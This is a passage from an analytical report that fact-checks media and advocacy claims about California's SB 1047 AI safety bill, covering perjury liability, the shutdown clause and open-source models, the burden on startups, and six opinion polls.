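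The rarity of perjury cases is only partly reassuring, because the figures come mostly from ordinary witnesses and forms, and nobody had experience with sworn forecasts about catastrophic AI. Brookings, however, argued that lying about a safety protocol might deserve criminal punishment given the size of the harms at stake. For example, it would be hard to defend an executive on grounds of innovation if they hid a test result showing that a model could help make a biological weapon.

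### Two test reports from before the amendments

The July 15 Fortune article and the August 14 New York Times article, two of the five test reports published before the clause was removed, handled the claim differently. Neither has a reporter repeating the Y Combinator sentence.

Goldman mentioned perjury twice in Fortune. The first mention accurately described the certification. The second summarized the objections of Daniel Jeffries, the startup founder, who thought the bill's essence hadn't changed and cited the perjury requirement as an example. Goldman never explained what would count as perjury, or that an honest mistake wouldn't. The article quoted from Wiener's July 1 letter but left out its first numbered point, which addressed this.

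In the passage Goldman did take from the letter, Wiener maintained that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill's July 3 text allowed the attorney general to sue over any violation and seek a civil penalty, even if no one had been harmed. Only orders to change, shut down or delete a model required harm or an imminent threat. Goldman attributed the claim, which favored the bill, to Wiener but repeated it without checking it.

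Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, whose article the NZ Herald reprinted, avoided the legal term when they summarized the critics' worry about liability. Companies, they wrote, would have to make "a legal promise that their models are safe before they release them". This is a fair attempt at plain English, and it spared readers the image of founders in handcuffs. But it is only loosely true:

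- The certification promised that the company had complied with the bill, not that the model was safe.
- The required assurance was "reasonable", and the bill tolerated risks that weren't unreasonable.
- The company had to assess the model and put safeguards in place before release, but the sworn document could come up to 30 days afterward.

The sentence also attributes the worry to critics but states the reason for it as fact, so readers would probably assume both sides agreed that the "legal promise" was in the bill. A sentence of about the same length could have shown readers what the dispute was about: "Companies would have to certify that they had followed the bill's safety rules, and executives who knowingly lied could face perjury charges."

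Two articles are too few to show how the press in general treated the claim, but they show that a reporter could omit the false version and still leave readers unable to judge it when they came across it elsewhere.

### After the clause came out

The final bill replaced the sworn certification with a "statement of compliance" and removed the perjury penalty. The same senior officer had to sign the statement, which still had to cover possible harms and the chance that the safety protocol would fail, forecasts that critics had called impossible to make. Brookings doubted that the change would make much difference in practice.

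Under the new standard of reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of a company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how the company compared with other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. These factors gave companies more guidance than the old standard's one-sentence definition. Brookings thought the new standard probably meant less rigorous safety and more legal certainty, and suspected that misrepresentations of the old standard had helped get it removed.

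Opponents drew a different lesson from the amendment. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* told readers that the criminal liability was gone, but described the earlier bill as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models" and claimed that Wiener had denied this and then fixed it. The amendment doesn't show that the earlier bill would have done this, since a senator might remove a clause because it was dangerous, or because it was losing him votes and he thought he could do without it.

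The bill's defenders could be careless as well. *Lies and deception*, which Lovely wrote with a co-author after the amendments, called Y Combinator's sentence "flatly untrue" and supported this mainly by quoting Wiener. It mentioned that the amendments had replaced "assurance" with "care", but not that they had also removed the perjury penalty, which was the most useful fact for anyone still worried about jail.

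### False, exaggerated or a fair warning?

The sentence in Y Combinator's letter was false. A developer who merely fails to foresee a misuse does not commit perjury under California law, and Y Combinator could have learned this from a public jury instruction. The claim that companies had to certify their models as incapable of causing harm was also false.

Ng exaggerated in his article. He was right about the penalty and about how hard the certification would be to write, but he did not clearly distinguish losing a civil case from committing a crime. In August, a16z defended the statement that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". That statement was literally true for any company with a covered model, but misleading to founders who would never train one.

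The narrower objection was that executives shouldn't have to swear to forecasts under untested standards when a prosecutor might scrutinize their statements. This was a fair warning. Lengerich had made most of this objection by June 7, two weeks before the startups' letter, and it would have given reporters a better story than the claim about jail did.

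## The claim that the bill would end open-source AI

Critics gave two reasons why SB 1047 would end open-source AI, meaning models whose trained weights anyone may download and change. The first was that the shutdown rule would make open release impossible, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The second was that companies would stop releasing open models because they might be liable for what strangers did with them. The first claim had some basis in the bill that Wiener introduced and almost none in the final text, but the second remained a reasonable concern after every amendment.

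As early as April 3, the California Chamber of Commerce combined two of its objections to the bill in a single sentence of a summary, warning that developers would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses they couldn't control (CalChamber 2024). That made it easy to treat the two as one objection that a single correction could settle.

### Four versions of the shutdown clause

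The original version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown more broadly than later versions did. Wiener narrowed the definition three times.

| Text | What the developer had to be able to stop |
|---|---|
| February 7 | The model and all copies and derivatives, on devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
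| June 5 | The same, but only on devices held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, and with an exception for some licensed models |
| June 20 | Training, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| August 19 | Training, and any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer" |

The bill's February text was a problem for open-source AI because its shutdown requirement referred to "a person", which could have meant anyone with a copy of the model, and no company can shut down a model on a stranger's laptop. Brookings later wrote that the versions before June 20 had "unambiguously" required developer control, but that is wrong about the February text.

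Even so, the February bill still allowed open release. The shutdown duty lasted only until the developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. After that, the developer could have published the model without being able to shut it down. The bill's supporters likewise said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could open-source any covered model they had tested and reasonably found not to be highly hazardous.

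The June 5 exception covered models obtained under a license that the owner grants automatically and without negotiation, as is typical of open-source licenses. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented it as an answer to open-source advocates. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret, and it had a point, because the clause described open-source licensing without using the term.

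The June 20 amendments replaced this with the shorter list in the table. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because developers would need to shut down only the models they controlled. They added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model rather than into the model itself.

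But in September, Brookings identified a gap in the new wording. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "derivative", and the shutdown duty applied only to derivatives that a developer controlled. On that reading, a downloaded copy was exempt. However, the duty also applied to "a covered model", with no mention of control, and a model is still a covered model after its developer publishes it. Brookings therefore thought it was unclear whether opponents who made the shutdown claim that summer had misrepresented the bill.

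The reading that exempted copies outside a developer's control was much stronger. If developers had to be able to stop every published copy, the words "controlled by a developer" would have had almost no effect. A California court would probably also have considered the committee's explanation. Still, a company about to publish a model that cost $100 million to train would have had reason to want clearer wording. Wiener clarified the bill in August by adding the same four words to the item about covered models.

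Some opponents kept criticizing older versions of the bill. On August 19, the day the final changes entered the text, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) included a statement that the bill required a shutdown of a model "and all derivative models". The statement also described a test based on "similar performance", which the June amendments had removed.

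Critics had a better argument about a clause that got much less attention, which required developers to protect a covered model against "unsafe post-training modifications". Developers can't do that once anyone can download the weights. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by an opponent, argued that this would make large open models hard to develop or use in California. The August text kept the clause but required only "reasonable" protections that suited the model's risks. Developers could probably still have published a model that had tested as safe, but the attorney general could have cited the clause against a company that published a dangerous one.

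### Who answered for a modified copy

The company that trained a covered model would also have had safety duties for most modified versions of it. Someone else would have become the responsible developer only by changing the model a great deal.

Wiener also revised that rule several times. Brookings noted that under the May 16 version, another developer could alter a model indefinitely without taking on the liability. The June 5 text kept the original developer responsible unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power of the original training. Two weeks later the threshold became 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August Wiener added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. MultiState quoted an explanation that the original developer stayed responsible below the threshold because it "did most of the work."

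A small amount of additional training can change a model's behavior. The committee staff, who supported the bill, explained this problem better than most of its opponents. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The bill, however, held the original developer responsible until someone had fine-tuned the model using nearly a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety over that range. Their solution was to let the new state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

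The August definition of a derivative also seems to contain a mistake. In the California Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning stayed below the computing threshold and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this might have excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $500, exempting the changes that worried open-source developers. A court might well have treated this as a slip, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. The bill also still required the original developer to test for the risks of later modifications.

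The bill limited liability to critical harm, so a company wouldn't have faced a claim under it if someone used its model to write spam or make a deepfake. The final text also excluded harm unless the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. According to the guide, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

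Open-source licenses usually disclaim responsibility for what users do, but a developer could not have escaped liability under the bill this way, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted that liability to a user in exchange for access. A company that has published a model's weights also cannot watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it sold access through its own website, so it would have depended almost entirely on the tests and safeguards it had completed before release.

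### Why Meta might have withheld Llama

The most important example was Llama, Meta's family of language models. People had downloaded the models more than 300 million times, and startups could build on them without paying to train their own. In a June letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the bill would discourage the release of models like Llama.

The argument depended on future models, since the bill covered none that existed. If Meta later trained a Llama large enough to be covered and published it with safeguards against helping with weapons, someone could remove the safeguards and use the model in an attack. Brookings reported that committed people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The attorney general could argue that Meta should have expected someone to remove the safeguards,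 and a jury would have to decide whether publishing the model was reasonable.

Meta could have defended itself by pointing to its testing, to the practices of comparable developers, or to evidence that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. It could also have afforded the civil penalty. Damages were the bigger danger, because the state could seek those too, and a critical harm could involve $500 million in losses or mass deaths. A company that gives a model away might decide that the benefits weren't worth the risk.

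There was some evidence that Meta would withhold a model over regulation. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that the company had recently decided to withhold from Europe advanced models that worked with images as well as text, a decision she blamed on European rules. But the example is limited, because a company can also hold back a product to pressure regulators, and European rules covered much more than catastrophic harm.

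If tests showed that a future Llama could help an amateur make a biological weapon, keeping its weights private would have been the bill's intended result. The loss would have come from companies withholding models that were probably safe because cautious lawyers refused to approve them. Brookings added that ordinary negligence law might already require similar care, in which case the bill would have changed less than either side assumed. Nobody knew how often a company would have held back a safe model, so critics could fairly claim that the liability would discourage open releases, but not that it would end them.

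### Mozilla, Hugging Face and Lawrence Lessig

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Wiener on the bill but still objected to it. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported on September 4 that Mozilla thought the $10 million fine-tuning category could catch many small open-source developers. That seems unlikely, because a developer would have had to start with a covered model and spend more than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune it, which few small projects could afford.

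Mozilla's broader objection was more persuasive. Mozilla argued that a few large companies increasingly controlled AI and that the bill would reinforce this, "harming the open-source community and making AI less safe — not more." Outside researchers can inspect an open model and find problems its developer missed. If the largest companies stopped publishing their best models, those researchers would have to rely on whatever access the companies gave them. The committee staff acknowledged the benefit of outside inspection but warned that people can also alter open models more easily for harmful purposes.

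In Fortune, Yacine Jernite had raised Hugging Face's concern about who counts as the developer when a coalition of researchers trains a model. The final text partly addressed this by defining a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, but it also required a senior corporate officer to sign the yearly statement of compliance. A loose coalition of universities and volunteers might have no such officer, and its members might reasonably have worried about which of them would be liable.

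Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, a system of licenses for sharing work freely, joined Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in signing a letter that endorsed the bill. They argued that within years AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that this was likely enough to justify safety tests and "common-sense precautions". They also compared AI regulation unfavorably with the rules for sandwich shops.

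That argument is especially strong for open models, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability after release can't recall the copies. It doesn't address Mozilla's worry about concentrated power, but Lessig's signature showed that someone could care a great deal about open sharing and still want companies to test the largest models before release.

### Fei-Fei Li's article in Fortune

The best-known version of the open-source claim came from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. On August 6, Fortune published her opinion article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She predicted that the bill would damage public institutions, universities and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants.

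Li first argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone misused it. She wrote that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use. The original developer could indeed be liable, but the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use, and its $100 million threshold excluded budding coders. Li mentioned the threshold several paragraphs later and acknowledged that academic models fell below it, but she worried that the bill might cover universities if governments invested much more in their research.

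Li's second objection was to the kill switch. She wrote that models above the threshold would need a mechanism for shutting them down "at any time", and that programmers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. She concluded that this would "devastate the open-source community". The June amendments had been in the bill for almost seven weeks, and under the more natural reading of the text, a downloaded copy needed no such mechanism. Li didn't mention the amendments or the ambiguity in the text, which would have helped her case.

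The July text let a court order the deletion of a model in some cases. But such an order would have applied to whoever had violated the law, and the bill gave the original developer no way to access other people's computers.

Li's third argument, which built on her second, was that losing open models would hurt universities because students learn by studying them. She called the bill a "death knell" for academic AI. Losing future Llama models would certainly have hurt academic research, but the plausible cause of that loss was liability, not the kill switch Li blamed.

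Li also criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes. Her article never mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties, so a reader who knew nothing else about SB 1047 could have concluded that it was a failed attempt to deal with bias. Li ended by offering to work with Wiener on something better.

### From Fortune to Congress

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the article the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The same day, Lofgren made both open-source claims in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that companies would stop releasing open models because they would be liable for misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build on a system whose developer could "pull the plug at any time".

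Lofgren's letter resembles Li's article but doesn't cite it, and the Chamber had been making both arguments since April. The letter was more careful than the article. Lofgren acknowledged that the dangers of open models might justify the precautions but argued that the evidence didn't yet support this. She cited a July report in which a federal agency advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them for new risks.

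Wiener answered on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill was "clear" that a developer had no duty to shut down a model it no longer possessed, for example after open-sourcing it. The wording was somewhat less clear than that, and he fixed it in the next set of amendments. The letter didn't address Lofgren's prediction that liability would lead companies to stop publishing models.

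On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom, warning about the bill's effect on open source. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy", wording close to that of Lofgren's own letter. Pelosi then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement quoted by KQED. She cited Li as a leading expert and repeated the warning about unintended consequences. Within two weeks, a claim from an opinion article had the backing of a former Speaker of the House, which gave reporters covering her statement a new reason to mention it.

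Sunny Gandhi replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. He called the claim that the bill would slow open-source innovation "inaccurate" and pointed to the limit on the shutdown rule and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. But the threshold helped a developer only when someone else had spent that much fine-tuning its model, so it didn't address a company's worry about a $2.50 modification.

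### The missing disclosure

Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, had recently invested in Li's AI startup, which was worth about $1 billion. Fortune's readers weren't told about the investment. Lovely reported the omission in The Nation on August 15.

Fortune doesn't appear to have corrected the omission. In February 2026, the article's page still described Li only as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'" and mentioned neither the investment nor the company. The page had a standard notice that opinion articles represent their authors' views, but the notice didn't cover authors' financial interests.

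The investment doesn't show that Li was insincere. Her academic career gave her many reasons to care about open research, and Lovely assumed a motive nobody has demonstrated when describing her article as "parroting" the firm's talking points. But she was writing about the bill's effect on "little tech", a phrase her investor used in its campaign, and readers would have wanted to know about the investment. Fortune was mainly responsible for the omission, since its editors chose how to introduce her.

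Other outlets introduced Li by her academic credentials. CalMatters called her a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and Government Technology identified her as a co-founder of Stanford's Human-Centered AI lab. Both descriptions were correct, but they made her sound like an independent academic, while most other prominent opponents were companies and investors.

### Gary Marcus's reply

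Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has founded AI companies, answered Li in an open letter. He had known her for years and assumed that she was writing in good faith. He compared her main claims with the bill one at a time, as a fact-check in Fortune might have done.

He wrote that the bill required developers to take reasonable precautions against a short list of severe harms, not to predict every use. As he understood the latest version, the kill switch didn't apply to open models that had left the developer's control. He added that companies that could spend $100 million on training were "not exactly 'little-tech'". He also noted that Li had proposed no alternative for dealing with catastrophic risks, and asked her to reconsider.

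Marcus was right on each of these points, with a small reservation about the June wording. But like Wiener, he answered the shutdown claim and not the stronger version of the liability claim. Large companies can also decide against publishing a model, and if Meta had stopped releasing Llama, small companies would have lost access to it even though the bill didn't cover them. Li had hinted at this problem, which deserved a reply, when she wrote about students and open models.

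### The test reports

At least four of the ten test reports carried one of the two claims. On July 31, Tech Brew described the problem of shutting down other people's copies of a model, almost six weeks after the amendment that addressed it. Fortune's July 15 article covered the worry that developers would be responsible for models others had modified. CalMatters and the Associated Press reported that the bill would discourage open release.

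CalMatters handled the claim fairly well in its August 12 report, which The Markup also published as *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The report attributed the claim to the bill's opponents and to Meta, and explained why startups exempt from the bill might still depend on models it covered. It gave the $100 million threshold just before the claim, so readers could see that the direct burden fell on large developers. It didn't mention the kill switch.

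CalMatters was less helpful about the liability itself. In its summary, Meta argued that developers feared being responsible for "all the ways their code might be used by others". The bill dealt with catastrophic uses, which the article had listed much earlier but did not connect to Meta's complaint. It also did not explain when responsibility passed to someone who had modified a model. The article quoted Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicting that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. But three of the top six open models already came from China, so American developers faced strong competition with or without the bill.

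The Associated Press was much briefer in its September 29 report on the veto, writing that the bill would have discouraged developers from sharing open-source software and attributing the claim to critics only with "they said". "Discouraged" was a good choice of verb, since the final text clearly allowed open release but could still have made companies reluctant. "Open-source software" was too broad, because nearly all such software has nothing to do with covered models. Readers also could not tell from "they said" whether the prediction came from Meta, which would have decided whether to publish Llama, or from a politician repeating what someone else had written.

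## The claim that startups would bear the burden, and the polls that repeated it

The third claim, that startups would bear the burden of SB 1047, is the easiest to check against the final text. The bill's safety duties applied only to developers of covered models, and a model was covered only if it passed both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. A company whose models fell below either threshold would not have had to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor.

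The bill did not exempt companies based on size. A startup with ten employees that spent $150 million on one very large training run could have been covered, while a big corporation that trained only cheap models would not have been. Only computing costs counted toward the threshold, not salaries or data. The final text from the California Legislature required developers to use the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a supplier's discount would not have lowered the cost that counted.

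### Three startups

Three examples show how the thresholds worked. They use the price of computing power that the law firm Foley & Lardner gave in its summary of the bill's July text, roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| What the startup does | Cost threshold | Computing threshold, at that price | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model for $20 million | Below $100 million | About 2 × 10^25 operations; the bill required more than 10^26 | No |
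| Spends $5 million fine-tuning a covered model | Below $10 million | About 5 × 10^24; the bill required 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Spends $12 million fine-tuning a covered model | Above $10 million | About 1.2 × 10^25; the bill required 3 × 10^25 | Probably not |

The bill would have exempted the first startup regardless of how much computing power its $20 million bought. It would also have exempted the second startup and left the safety duties with the company that trained the original model.

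In the third case, the startup would have passed the cost threshold, but at 2024 prices it would have needed about $30 million to reach the computing threshold. Computing prices would have had to fall by 60 percent for $12 million to be enough. From 2027, the state could also have lowered the computing threshold. If either happened, the startup would have counted as a developer and needed a protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit, even though it had started from someone else's model.

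Short summaries usually left this out. Even Brookings described the second category only as models fine-tuned at a cost of over $10 million, which made the bill sound broader than it was.

### When computing power alone was enough

People quoted the $100 million figure from the start, but the definition in the bill's February text had no cost threshold. The figure was an estimate of what it would cost to train a model with 10^26 operations. Akin's client alert of February 8, *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), put that cost at over $100 million, and the sponsors' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, used the same number.

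The estimate would have gone out of date as computing got cheaper. If prices fell by 80 percent, $20 million would buy 10^26 operations. A startup that used slightly more would have been covered under the February text but exempt under the final one. Brookings gives this as the reason for adding a cost threshold.

By June, the bill's definition also required a cost above $100 million, according to an analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The case for warning that the bill might catch startups was therefore reasonable in March but much weaker in July.

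Fine-tuning was an exception, because its $10 million minimum was added only in August. Before then, a16z claimed in its answer to Wiener that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings lists this among the misrepresentations of the bill and blames a misreading of the word "developer". The claim had some basis in the bill's wording at the time, but it still misled startups, few of which could have afforded the roughly $30 million of computing power needed to reach the threshold.

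### "Little Tech"

The firm knew the bill had thresholds. When Midha described the bill in June, he first explained that it was designed for models above certain levels of computing and cost, then discussed developers' liability for what others did with their models.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was less careful. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, claimed that the bill "discriminates against AI startup developers" because startups rely on frontier models, large companies favor "derivative models", and the bill was stricter about frontier models. This is close to the reverse of the truth. Very few startups could have trained a covered model, many more might have modified one, and the bill left the original developer responsible for most modified copies. The page never mentions the cost threshold. It also criticizes a certification that the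 June amendments removed, so it may have been out of date by the summer. Fei-Fei Li's "budding coders and entrepreneurs" were also far below the threshold.

The conservative Heritage Foundation made a better version of this argument in a June 12 commentary, *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), arguing that the bill would create barriers to entry and entrench a few giants. A startup that wants to compete with OpenAI eventually has to train a very large model, and the bill would then have applied to it. But the cost of compliance may not have stopped a company that could already spend $100 million on computing, and the commentary's description of the barriers as "insurmountable" seems much too strong.

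Politico's June 21 headline about the startups' letter called the opposition "Little Tech". The label suited the founders who signed, many of whom ran small companies, but it described the organizations behind the campaign poorly. As The American Prospect pointed out in August, a16z and Y Combinator had both invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and a16z also had a stake in Facebook, whose board included a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen. The bill was much more likely to cover those two companies than the startups. The founders' worries may still have been sincere, but a reader who saw only the headline would have assumed that small companies were the ones being regulated.

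The "Little Tech" label was still in use a month after the veto, when Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) profiled Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy. BNN Bloomberg ran the same story as *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024). The profile credited Lowe with orchestrating the California campaign and cited Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate, who considered the campaign particularly influential.

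### Startups that build on other companies' models

The threshold does not rule out an indirect burden on startups that build products on models bigger companies publish or rent out. If Meta had stopped publishing its most advanced Llama models, a startup using them would have had to pay for a closed model, settle for an older one or switch to a foreign one.

Startups that already paid for access to a closed model had less to fear. The developer might have released its next model later, or raised its prices to cover audits and testing. But it would have spread the cost of audits and testing over all its customers, and that cost would probably have been small compared with the cost of training, which was more than $100 million.

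The startup would not have taken on the safety duties in either case. The final text counted a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative", but the duties stayed with the model's developer. The indirect claim is therefore that startups could lose a supplier. It depends on the prediction that companies would withhold safe models, which nobody could test. The argument was still legitimate, but opponents weakened it by mixing it with warnings about fines that startups would never have paid.

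### The threshold in the test reports

At least four of the ten test reports, those by the Associated Press, Goldman, CalMatters and Tech Brew, gave the $100 million figure. The CalMatters report, which The Markup also ran, put the figure close enough to the startup claim for readers to tell the direct version of that claim from the indirect one. Tech Brew's was the least helpful because it left four paragraphs between Wiener's assurance and the figure.

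The startup claim was easier for reporters to address than the claims about jail and open source. They needed a paragraph to explain perjury but only four words, "more than $100 million," to give the bill's threshold for training costs. A reporter who included that figure had done most of the checking, even without stating a conclusion about startups.

### "No current model"

The coverage also repeatedly reported that no existing AI model had reached the threshold. The Associated Press put this in terms of cost in July, reporting that no model had yet cost $100 million. The American Prospect did the same in August, writing that $100 million was more than the estimate for "any known model".

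Public information contradicted the version of the claim about money. Asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it cost more than that. Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, estimated in April 2024 that training GPT-4 had used $78 million worth of computing power and training Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. These figures are rough, and Altman may have been counting more than computing, but the Gemini Ultra estimate was nearly twice the bill's $100 million threshold.

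The bill probably still covered no existing model, because of its computing-power threshold. The *AI Index* put Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of what the bill required. Fortune's August 26 report attributed to Wiener the accurate statement that no existing model was large enough to be covered. The mistaken version was only slightly different, but it made the bill seem further from applying to real models than it was. Companies were already spending enough to pass the cost threshold, and a model trained with a little over twice Gemini Ultra's computing power would have passed both.

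### Six polls

Both sides also used polls to show that Californians agreed with them. The first, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), found 77 percent support for the bill in May. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, followed with *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* in July and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* in August.

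The California Chamber of Commerce then commissioned the only one of these polls to find more opposition than support. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Two more polls came out in September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. One was YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), for the political arm of the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate was another sponsor of the bill. The other was AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

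| Dates in 2024 | Commissioned by | Who answered | Support | Oppose | Case presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety | 800 likely California voters | 77% | Not published | For |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | 59% | 20% | Both |
| August 4–5 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | Both |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | Against |
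| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% | For |
| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute, with a critic of the bill | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | Both |

The two August polls show how much the wording mattered. Each pollster questioned about a thousand Californians, and the Chamber's interviews began four days after AIPI's ended. AIPI found supporters ahead by 40 points, while the Chamber found opponents ahead by 18. The Chamber polled only likely voters, but neither that slight difference in samples nor sampling error could plausibly explain a 58-point gap.

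In its poll question, the Chamber told respondents that the bill would require "small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that companies might leave and take jobs with them, and didn't mention safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks. Just before that, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Eleven million is well over half the number of payroll jobs the state had.

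A Chamber spokeswoman, Denise Davis, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. At most, that is true of the size of the penalties. They could reach tens of millions of dollars, but a company that owed that much could hardly be called a small startup. The penalties were also for breaking the bill's own rules, not for ignoring officials' orders.

The sponsors' polls had the opposite fault. The Center for AI Safety's question described companies testing powerful systems that might shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and then adding "reasonable safeguards". Almost anyone would support that, and the question gave no reason to oppose it. YouGov used nearly the same text four months later. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presented the new result as an echo of the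 earlier one, but similar answers to nearly the same one-sided question are weak confirmation.

The 80 percent in that headline came from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. The published results for that question show no "not sure" answer, although 10 percent had been unsure on the first question.

AIPI also repeated the startup claim when it presented both sides in its July poll. The full questionnaire, AIPI (2024), told respondents that opponents worried such laws would "hit small AI developers and open source developers hardest", but didn't give the threshold they needed to judge this. It also shows that support was soft, since 59 percent supported the bill but only 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38 percent weren't sure.

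The September AIPI poll is the best of the six. After criticism of the earlier surveys, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of the bill. Their main question set the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons against the danger of concentrating power and harming open-source AI. Supporters led by 37 points. A later question added the warning about startups and lists of prominent people on each side, and the lead fell to 15 points, 48 percent to 33. Because the question added both at once, nobody can tell which one changed people's answers.

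Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so all six polls measured reactions to a short description. A clear majority supported the bill when pollsters used the fairest description. None of the published questions mentioned the $100 million threshold, the one fact that would have settled whether small companies had to comply.

### Who reported the wording

Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's poll result in late August, just before the final votes, and noted that other polls had found very different views. The Chamber hadn't yet published the full results, but Garrison Lovely obtained them and printed the question in The American Prospect on August 28, the day of the Assembly vote. The article called the survey a "push poll". It quoted Wiener, who complained that the survey described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", and an unaffiliated Democratic strategist,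 who called the question "really badly biased".

The Chamber's survey was a real poll with a very leading question, so calling it a "push poll" is a little unfair. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, run with no interest in the answers. The Chamber's pollster questioned a normal sample and reported their answers. Printing the question was still the most useful thing any outlet did with the polls, because readers could see the problem for themselves.

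Lovely examined the supporters' polls less closely. The article said that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had commissioned the poll with the 77 percent result and co-sponsored the bill, but didn't mention that the question left out the opponents' arguments. It printed only a neutral description of the bill from AIPI's latest survey, which had found 70 percent support, and none of the arguments that respondents heard.

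David Binder Research's summary and Rosenblatt's memo both print the question asked but do not name the client. Economic Security Project Action disclosed in its press release on the YouGov poll that it had co-sponsored the bill, but did not include the question's wording. After the veto, an opinion article in The Guardian reported the release's figure as 80 percent of "Americans", although YouGov had asked registered voters to choose between two answers.

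## August 2024: a divided Silicon Valley becomes the story

SB 1047 became a national story in the second week of August, when the Wall Street Journal, CalMatters and the New York Times reported on the technology industry's opposition to the bill. The Wall Street Journal's *AI companies fight to stop California safety rules*, published on August 7, opened with startups and technology giants "rallying to kill a bill". On August 12, CalMatters explained why Silicon Valley was trying so hard to kill it. The New York Times followed on August 14 with *A California Bill to Regulate A.I. Causes Alarm in Silicon Valley*, which the Benton Institute (2024) listed in its daily news digest.

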